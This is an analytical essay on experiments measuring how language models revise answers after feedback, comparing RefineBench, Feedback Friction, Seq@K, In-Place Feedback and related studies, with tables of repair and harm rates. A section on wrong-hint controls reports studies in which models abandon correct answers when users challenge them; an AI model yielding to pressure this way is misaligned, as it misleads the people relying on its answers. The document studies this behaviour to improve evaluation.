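The unmet items helped much more in later turns. One reason is that GPT-4.1 checked each new response, so the model received an up-to-date list of its failures. Another may be that a response that had passed was still counted as passing in later turns. No model's pass rate ever fell from one turn to the next in the guided condition, whereas Llama's fell from 49.5% to 48.2% over its last two revisions with the full criteria. If only the guided condition was scored this way, some of its advantage came from the scoring.

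### When the feedback is the marking scheme

A high score in the guided condition may show only that a model can satisfy a rubric it has been given, because the hints nearly repeat the grading questions.

Items vary a lot in how much they give away. One problem gives the moves of a chess game and asks who played White. Its first item requires the correct name, so pointing out that failure reveals only that the answer is wrong. In a mathematics problem, a marble jumps at random between numbered bins until it escapes or melts. One item requires the response to recognise that the chance of escape is constant over long stretches of bins, which is the key step in the solution. In an ecology problem, the model must pick the three correct entries from a list of eight, and one item states that they are "1, 4, and 8".

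The experts assessed the items as grading criteria, so their approval doesn't show that the items are suitable as hints. An item that states the right answer is a good criterion, but it reveals a lot when used as a hint. The instructions for drafting checklists encouraged such items by asking for specific knowledge and intermediate conclusions from the reference answer.

Lee and colleagues chose the design because it lets them control the feedback, which they say earlier studies had rarely done. It also imitates two kinds of user request, those that specify what to change and those that just ask for something better. They estimate that 10.24% of about 159,000 queries in a collection of real ChatGPT conversations asked for some form of refinement. When a request specifies changes, they want to measure "the ability to precisely adopt the requested changes".

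Testing models with detailed hints is reasonable because people often need specific changes made. When a client asks a lawyer to add a paragraph about remedies, the lawyer should add it, and a model that does so reliably is useful. But the guided score measures how well a model follows instructions while revising. Claude Opus 4.1's guided score of 98.4% therefore does not show that it could repair almost any flawed answer after an ordinary hint, since ordinary hints seldom list everything the grader will check.

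A lenient grader would make the problem worse, because a model could pass an item by repeating its wording. The grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with human annotators 90% of the time. When it checked the reference answers, it rejected only 1.1% of the items, so it seldom rejects good work. Its errors may therefore be mostly lenient, although 90% agreement alone can't show this.

The condition with half of the checklist leaves some grading criteria out of the hints, but it does not settle the objection. Models accurately addressed the items they received and still had trouble with the others. The drafting instructions asked for items with as little correlation as possible, so even a sound repair of one fault would not be expected to fix another. The result is better evidence that models struggle to find further faults than that their repairs are superficial.

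An evaluator could check the repairs by writing a second set of criteria for the same faults and keeping it out of the feedback. For problems with a single right answer, comparing final answers would be enough if the evaluator excludes problems whose checklist items state the answer.

### Giving a model the location of its error

An older experiment by Tyen and colleagues gave the model much less information than a checklist item does. Their 2023 study found that models often fail to locate the first error in a chain of reasoning, and they also tested what happens when a model starts again from that error.

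They used 2,186 chains of reasoning that Google's PaLM 2 had written on five kinds of puzzle. Annotators, or a program in the case of bracket puzzles, marked the first wrong step. PaLM 2 kept everything before that step, wrote a different version of the step and continued to a new answer. No message explained what was wrong. For comparison, Tyen and colleagues repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step. The results, in per cent, were:

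| Puzzle | Repair rate, true location | Repair rate, random location | Harm rate, true location | Harm rate, random location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
| Closing brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

The harm rates are above zero even when the model is told the true location of the mistake, because some chains reached the right answer despite a mistake. Most puzzles had only 45 right answers, so these rates are rough.

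Tyen and colleagues conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck in self-correction. Supplying the true location of the mistake helped on every puzzle. A random location produced between 29% and 59% as many repairs, so trying again explains some of the benefit but not all of it. But even with the true location, most wrong answers stayed wrong, so PaLM 2 clearly had trouble fixing mistakes as well.

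The harm from spoiling right answers also matters more when the first-attempt score is high. Tyen and colleagues measured how often correction fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones on the puzzles about swapped objects. They calculate that these rates would raise a score of 50% to 68.6% but lower a score of 99% to 92.8%.

### Three levels of feedback on planted faults

A more recent experiment separates the steps with current models. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took good answers to 500 difficult questions, many about programming or mathematics, and had Gemini 3 Flash make four faulty versions of each answer. One version left out an essential detail, for example by shortening a database command that deletes inactive users so that it deletes all users. The others swapped cause and effect, replaced a name or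 number, or reversed a logical condition.

A model then tried to improve the damaged answer, either without feedback or with one of three messages. The weakest said only that something was wrong, the next identified the problem, and the strongest explained how to fix it. The share of faults repaired, in per cent, was:

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| There is a problem | 89.7 | 59.5 |
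| What the problem is | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

Gemini found and repaired most of the faults unaided, in sharp contrast to the RefineBench results. The kind of fault probably explains much of the difference. A command that deletes the wrong users conflicts with the request and with the rest of the answer, so a capable reader can spot it without a marking scheme. Gemini may also have had an advantage because the same model planted the faults.

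For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the last step was the largest. Telling it that there was a problem added 10.3 points, telling it what the problem was added 6.4 more, and telling it how to fix the problem added another 15. Qwen seems to have been as weak at fixing faults as at finding them. Gemini's three steps were all about 3 points. The strongest feedback added 31.6 points for Qwen and only 9.3 for Gemini, but these gains are 62% and 68% of the faults that each model left without feedback.

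These comparisons are approximate because Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested the two weaker messages on 400 answers and the strongest on 2,000, and their text gives somewhat lower figures for Qwen than their table does (42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with the strongest message). The judge also used the strongest message to decide whether a response was fixed, so the same concern about hints and grading criteria applies, though less strongly because each answer had one definite fault.

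Feedback also helped in real conversations. Gemini dealt with a user's objection to an answer 70% of the time without seeing the objection and 89% of the time after seeing it. For Qwen, the figures were 26% and 53%. The judge agreed with human annotators much less on these conversations than on the planted faults, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain.

Grading revisions by general preference would miss many repairs that a check of the specific fault can detect. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected cases in which Gemini fixed a planted fault with feedback but not without it, then asked a stronger model which response was better. It chose the fixed response only 54.6% of the time, and only 34% of the time for the real conversations.

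### The wrong-hint control

All the feedback in these experiments described real shortcomings, so a model that always followed the feedback would do well even if it never checked whether the feedback was right. To detect this, an evaluator can run a wrong-hint control by giving the model false corrections to correct answers and measuring how many of those answers it abandons.

For the summing function, the two hints can be opposites. The faulty program, `sum(range(1, n))`, gets the true hint "Your range ends one number too early." The correct program, `sum(range(1, n + 1))`, gets the false hint "Your range ends one number too late." A model that checks the hints will change only the faulty program, while a model that simply follows them will change both and break the correct one.

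RefineBench's reworded items can't serve as false hints in this way, because they describe a good response. Telling a model that its answer "should accurately identify the main point" does no harm if the answer already does. A false hint has to recommend something wrong, such as marking entries 1, 5 and 8 as the correct ones in the ecology problem.

Models abandon right answers when users challenge them, but recent studies disagree about whether a challenge also helps them correct wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that an empty challenge, one that offers no alternative, led models to drop correct short answers to factual questions but didn't lead them to repair wrong ones. When the user stated another answer, the persuasive effect came almost entirely from that answer rather than from the expression of disagreement. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that an empty challenge can lead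 models to correct themselves if they have room to reason before they reply. Both findings could be right, since reasoning may uncover a calculation mistake but can't supply a fact the model never learned.

The wording of the challenge also affects which models look obedient. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven leading models in about 760,000 short replays of conversations. Some challenges asserted the opposite of the model's answer, while others only questioned it. The models' rankings under the two kinds of challenge were almost unrelated. On questions with a true answer, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work. Counting only how often each model changed its answer would not distinguish these behaviours.

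These results suggest that false hints should be as specific as true ones, and that the model should be allowed the same amount of reasoning after each. Specificity matters because "Are you sure?" and "The answer is 12" test different things. The evaluator also needs a neutral comparison, since a model changes some right answers whenever it reconsiders them. Huang and Zhang make this comparison by repeating each exchange without the user's challenge.

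A model's right answers tend to be on easier tasks, where it has better grounds for rejecting a false hint. The harm rate on those tasks could therefore make the model look more discerning than it would be on the tasks it failed. To avoid this, the evaluator can run each task several times and pick the tasks that the model solves only some of the time. The evaluator then gives true hints for the failed attempts and false hints for the successful ones, so the difficulty is the same for both. A true hint written for a failed attempt can often be reused as the false hint for a successful attempt at the same task, which also keeps the style the same.

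### Two models with the same repair rate

Suppose models A and B each solve 60 of 100 tasks on the first attempt. After true hints on the 40 failures, each repairs 30, so both have a repair rate of 75% and a gain of 30 points. The evaluator then gives false hints on the 60 right answers:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired after true hints | 30 of 40 (75%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |
| Score when only the failures receive hints | 90% | 90% |
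| Spoiled after false hints | 6 of 60 (10%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Score when every answer receives a hint | 84% | 48% |

An evaluation in which the models revise only their failed answers would rate them equally. When every answer gets a hint, model B's final score is 12 points below its first-attempt score.

Most people who give feedback are wrong only some of the time. If a share *f* of the right answers receives a false hint, and every wrong answer still receives a true one, the gains in points are

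$$G_A = 30 - 6f \qquad\qquad G_B = 30 - 42f$$

When 20% of right answers receive a false hint, model A gains 28.8 points and model B gains 21.6. Feedback lowers model B's overall score only if more than 71% of its right answers receive false hints.

The high harm rate suggests that model B seldom checks a hint before acting on it, but it doesn't show that the model is bad at making repairs. A hint such as "Your range ends one number too early" still leaves the model to work out which part of the code to change, and a model that follows hints without checking them may do that very well. If the hint states the answer, however, the model only has to follow it, and model B's 30 repairs are poor evidence of any skill.

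## Why an ability to refine may not show in the gain

Suppose the hint for the summing function is "Start the range at 0." The model changes `sum(range(1, n))` to `sum(range(0, n))`, which still leaves out n, so the score stays at 20% and the gain is zero even though the model followed the hint. A model can also fail to improve because it lacks the knowledge to fix the fault, because earlier mistakes in a long conversation mislead it, or because its revision breaks something that worked. You can't tell from the two scores which of these happened.

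### Requests that name no fault

In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) gave four models 50 tasks in each of three areas: research ideas, programming and mathematics. Each conversation had 12 turns. After the first attempt, they repeated a vague request, such as "Improve it", in some conversations. In others they repeated a specific one, such as to make the code faster or explain each step in more detail.

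In programming, the better models got their highest scores on the first attempt. Claude Sonnet 4 started at 90% in the conversations that asked for speed. Pass rates then fell quickly, often to almost zero by the fourth turn. Most of these programs were already right, so the request led the model to change working code. From the second turn on, the model also saw its previous output but not the task, so it could easily lose track of what the program had to do. Javaji and colleagues left out the task deliberately, as a stress test, but a coding agent can normally still see it. The collapse is therefore weak evidence about vague hints in ordinary use, especially since it also happened when the request was specific.

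In mathematics, later turns helped, and the wording of the request made a large difference. Llama 3.1 8B solved 6.9% of the competition problems at first. By the twelfth turn it reached about 82% when asked to elaborate on each step, 34% to 44% when told "Improve it" or "Make it better", and no more than 16% when told "Refine it". The 82% is surprisingly high for a small model that could no longer see the problem. The Gemini model that graded the answers saw all 12 at once, along with the reference solution, so it may have been too generous.

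### Near-perfect feedback in Feedback Friction

Jiang and colleagues tested near-perfect feedback on nine tasks: two sets of mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), two of trivia questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), three of multiple-choice questions (MMLU, MMLU Pro and GPQA), and two of five-digit multiplication (in base 10 and base 16). They used Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking (extra reasoning before the reply). After each wrong answer, the model received feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds, and could see all its earlier answers and feedback.

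The weakest of the three grades of feedback was only a statement that the answer was wrong. For the second grade, the model under test was given the correct answer, and a worked solution where one existed, and wrote a critique of its own answer. For the strongest, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the critique from the same material. A filter then masked the correct answer, including the letter of the correct option and alternative names for a person or place. In the multiplication tasks it also masked the partial products, because otherwise the model would only have had to add them up.

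Better feedback helped considerably. With critiques by GPT-4.1 mini, Maverick solved 22 of the 30 AIME problems (73.3%), compared with 14 when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA it reached 96.5%, 10.6 points higher than with the weakest feedback. Scores usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. In base 16, no model got above 20%. Even the best models finished 15–25% below their target accuracy on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA. Jiang and colleagues call this shortfall feedback friction.

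### How the target was computed

The target accuracy is the score an ideal model would reach if it successfully used all the feedback. Jiang and colleagues refer readers to their analysis of the remaining errors for the calculation, but that analysis contains no formula. They most likely assume that the ideal model solves every question except those where the feedback was poor or something else was wrong. If a model finishes at 90%, and 70% of its remaining errors are failures to follow sound feedback, its target would be 97%. In a footnote, they attribute the lower target on the base-16 task to imperfect feedback, which supports this interpretation.

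If so, the distance from the target and the share of errors due to resistance are not separate findings, because both come from the same classification. OpenAI's o4-mini read the exchanges for problems that the two versions of Claude had failed to solve, and assigned a cause to each. The results, in per cent of unsolved problems, were:

| Task | Resistance, Claude 3.7 | Resistance, with extended thinking | Poor feedback, Claude 3.7 | Poor feedback, with extended thinking |
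|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 64.6 | 62.8 | 28.0 | 30.8 |
| GPQA | 100.0 | 85.7 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| TriviaQA | 72.4 | 71.7 | 25.0 | 28.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Some of these percentages come from very few problems. AIME has only 30 in total, and the 85.7% on GPQA matches six out of seven.

Two people labelled a sample of errors from each task and agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time. This agreement is reassuring, but o4-mini's instructions included only the first five rounds of each exchange, so it couldn't judge the feedback in later rounds.

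One of the paper's examples of resistance is also doubtful. Llama 4 Scout was asked which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution and answered wheat. GPT-4.1 mini praised parts of its reasoning and advised it to review the historical timeline and find the crop that came first, but never plainly ruled out wheat. Scout chose wheat again. The instructions to o4-mini class feedback that is "too vague or generic" as bad feedback, so this case arguably belongs in that category. Wheat is also a defensible answer, since many histories start the Green Revolution with Norman Borlaug's work on wheat.

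GPT-4.1 mini could give wrong feedback even when it had the correct answer. In one law question, a homeowner stopped paying insurance premiums before a fire. According to o4-mini, the homeowner's best argument was that the insurer had an independent duty to pay. GPT-4.1 mini's feedback said instead that the duty usually depends on paying the premiums, which led the model away from the right option.

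### Faults the model can't fix

The target also assumes that sound feedback is enough for the model to solve the problem, which isn't always true when the filter has removed the answer. Feedback on a trivia question can describe the right person in detail, but a model that never learned the name still can't give it, and to someone reading the exchange this looks much like resistance to the feedback.

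The results for Llama 3.3 suggest that missing knowledge matters a lot. Jiang and colleagues had the model answer each question 100 times without feedback, and grouped the questions by how often it was right. On MMLU Pro, it was right less than about 10% of the time on 257 of 1,189 questions. The percentages in their chart imply that about 103 questions were still unsolved after the rounds of feedback, and that 78 of them came from this low-scoring group. They also imply that 30 of the 35 unsolved questions on TriviaQA came from the equivalent group. Some of these questions may have faulty answer keys.

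Missing knowledge can't explain every failure, though. GPQA and MMLU questions have four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would reach the right one by the fourth try. Jiang and colleagues found that models often kept returning to the same one or two options after being told they were wrong. This is the paper's most convincing evidence of friction, because it doesn't depend on the target accuracy or o4-mini's labels.

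The models' statements about the feedback did not predict what they did next. More than 95% of the time, they said that they understood it and had updated their beliefs. In one problem, the task was to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. Scout answered 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2. The feedback correctly explained that the boundaries of the central region are generally slanted relative to the sides. Scout restated this point accurately, then described the region as a square and answered 1/4 again.

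### Temperature and repeated answers

Every model except Claude 3.7 with extended thinking ran at temperature 0, which leaves little variation between tries. The prompt changes each round as the history grows, but if the wrong answer remains slightly more likely than the right one, the model will still repeat it. The temperature setting could therefore account for some of the friction.

Jiang and colleagues tested this with Scout and Maverick. Raising the temperature by 0.15 each round made the answers more varied but hardly improved the scores. They then had the model write 25 answers per round, discarded any it had already given, and chose at random from the rest. This raised scores further, on multiple-choice and other tasks, but no score reached the target.

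Part of this improvement would have happened without useful feedback, because the method rules out wrong options. A retry control with the same sampling would show how large that part is.

### Which explanations the researchers ruled out

Jiang and colleagues found no consistent link between friction and how often the people and things in PopQA appeared in Llama 3.3's training data, which they estimated from Wikipedia page views. Longer calculations did not seem to increase friction either, since Scout improved more on six-digit than on five-digit multiplication. Of the 141 five-digit multiplications that at least one of the three Llama models failed to solve, all three failed on only one. The overlap was larger on AIME, at five of 14 problems, so some problems may be too hard for this generation of models.

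Jiang and colleagues changed their conclusion about confidence between versions of the paper. In the first version, they measured confidence by the probability of the tokens in the model's answer and found no relationship with improvement. In the published version, they added semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. Models improved less on questions where their answers varied little, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that confident answers are harder to correct.

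That may be right, but a model whose answers vary is also more likely to succeed just by retrying, and the experiment does not control for this.

### Why RefineBench found almost complete repair

On RefineBench, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4% after receiving the criteria it had failed to meet. This is compatible with feedback friction, because the two experiments ask for different things:

| | Jiang and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
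|---|---|---|
| What the strongest feedback contains | A critique of the reasoning, with the answer masked | Each unmet criterion, as an instruction |
| What the model still has to do | Work out or remember the answer | Add or change text to meet each criterion |
| How the revision is graded | The final answer must match the key | GPT-4.1 answers yes or no to each criterion |

The filter in the other experiment would remove a RefineBench item that states the correct entries in a list. The grading also differs. A model can often meet a RefineBench criterion by adding a sentence about it, but the other experiment grades the final answer, which an added explanation can't correct.

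The final scores are also closer than the conclusions suggest. Maverick's 96.5% on GPQA is about two points below Claude Opus 4.1's score on RefineBench. Jiang and colleagues emphasise the remaining errors, while Lee and colleagues emphasise the improvement.

*Seq@K* offers a more direct test because it keeps the tasks the same and changes only whether the hint-giver can see the grading criteria. Five models answered questions from specialised fields in the CLBench benchmark. When the hint-giver could see the criteria, the models repaired 73.8% of those their first attempts had failed. When it couldn't, they repaired 36.8%, about the same as with independent new attempts (36.5%). A model can therefore seem good at repair or hardly able to use feedback, depending on whether the hint-giver has the criteria.

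### Editing the faulty text directly

A faulty answer normally stays in the conversation while the model revises it. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, suspected that this makes revision harder. They describe three ways revision fails: the model damages correct content, ignores the feedback and repeats its mistake, or makes the correction but goes wrong in the reasoning that follows.

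In their alternative, the user corrects the faulty passage in the model's own answer and deletes everything after it that depends on the mistake. The model then continues from the corrected text. Suppose a solution says 58 − 23 = 45 and then uses 45 in later steps. The user changes 45 to 35, deletes the later steps and lets the model finish, instead of sending it a message about the subtraction.

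In the main experiments, GPT-5 mini played the user. It wrote feedback with the correct answer in view, and then turned the feedback into an edit. Choi and colleagues also tested an intermediate version, in which the model received the edited answer in a new message but could still see the whole conversation. The scores after nine rounds, in per cent, were:

| Task and model | First attempt | Ordinary feedback | Edited answer in a new message | Continuing from the edit |
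|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 10.3 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| GPQA, Gemma 3 4B | 5.6 | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |
| MATH-hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| MATH-hard, Gemma 3 4B | 49.2 | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |

With the same source of feedback, Gemma gained 21.4 points on GPQA in an ordinary conversation and 47.6 points with direct editing. On GPQA, used here without answer options, most of the benefit came from the edit itself. On MATH-hard, it came mainly from letting the model continue the corrected solution instead of responding to a message.

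The larger gain from direct editing doesn't necessarily mean that the model has an ability that doesn't show with ordinary feedback. GPT-5 mini, which makes the edits, is much stronger than Qwen2.5 7B or Gemma 3 4B, so each edited answer is partly its work. A test on logic puzzles is more helpful because it used weaker feedback, such as "the name of House 1 is not Alice", which didn't include the right name. Direct editing still did better than ordinary feedback, so removing the mistake seems to help even when the correction isn't supplied.

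### Long conversations

Showing a model its failed attempt can make it more likely to repeat the failure. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models that call software tools. The models never wrote the exact failed call as their most likely output before it appeared in the conversation, but they did so on 19% of the test items when they could see the call and its error message. Most of the effect came from the call rather than the error message, which fits Verma's finding that models stay too close to a failed program.

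However, removing or summarizing the history does not reliably help. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* removed the earlier dialogue but kept the current draft and the latest feedback. This affected how often models stopped repeating themselves, but did not reliably raise their final success. In *Seq@K*, replacing earlier attempts with a summary made little difference in programming, but lowered success by 14.4 points on medical questions and by 6.1 points on CLBench questions.

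These results are consistent with the benefit of direct editing. A model that loses its history but keeps a faulty draft still has the mistake in its context, and a summary can leave out details needed for the next revision. Direct editing removes the mistake and keeps the work that led up to it. An evaluator should at least report what was in the model's context when it revised, because the same hints can produce different gains when that context differs.

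### Revisions that miss the point or break correct work

For *Seq@K*, Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether 842 revisions by other models had dealt with the feedback. Of these, 44% dealt with all of it, 34% with some and 22% with none. In one case, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on ways to earn extra money and was told to decline any other question. A user asked whether AI had made painting irrelevant, and GPT-5.2 answered. The feedback was that it should have declined. In four revisions, it kept the answer and changed only which painting job it recommended. After the same kind of feedback, Gemini 3 Flash added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

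In programming, 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revisions were identical to its previous attempt, compared with 6% for DeepSeek V3.2 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. A low gain for Qwen3 Coder Flash would be weak evidence about the quality of its repairs, since about half the time it didn't attempt one.

Many revisions addressed all the feedback but still failed because they broke a requirement the previous attempt had met. This was most common on tasks with several requirements, where one new fault cancels the credit for a successful repair. It may also have contributed to GPT-4.1 mini's decline under guidance in the interviewer test. Choi and colleagues measure such losses directly on their logic puzzles by counting how many correct cells stay correct after each revision.

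### Complete feedback and current models

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, which tested 19 models in 2026, is the closest counterpart to Feedback Friction with newer models. The models had to write text with an exact number of words, with particular words in particular places, or with limits on the number and length of sentences. A program reported every remaining violation, using the same rules that decided whether the text passed, so the feedback was specific, correct and complete. Each model could revise its text up to eight times.

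Averaged over the three kinds of task, GPT-5.6 Sol finished at 99.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%, while Qwen3 1.7B finished lowest at 17.4%. Size explains only part of the difference, because Llama 3.1 8B (75.8%) did much better than Qwen3 32B (56.0%). The first drafts don't explain it either. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B revised the same drafts by Qwen3 14B to an exact length, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 84.6% and Qwen3 14B on 15.8%.

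Some models did not act on even the simplest instruction. When the feedback told Qwen3 30B-A3B to cut up to 10 words from a text or add up to 20, it typically left the word count unchanged. For a model like this, a small gain does reflect a weakness in acting on feedback, at least when the task involves counting words.

The almost perfect scores of the strongest models show that they can follow complete feedback on tasks that need no special knowledge, but not that friction has disappeared from harder tasks. Of 30 CLBench tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 passed none at first and only half after five attempts, even though it could see the grading criteria when it wrote its own feedback.
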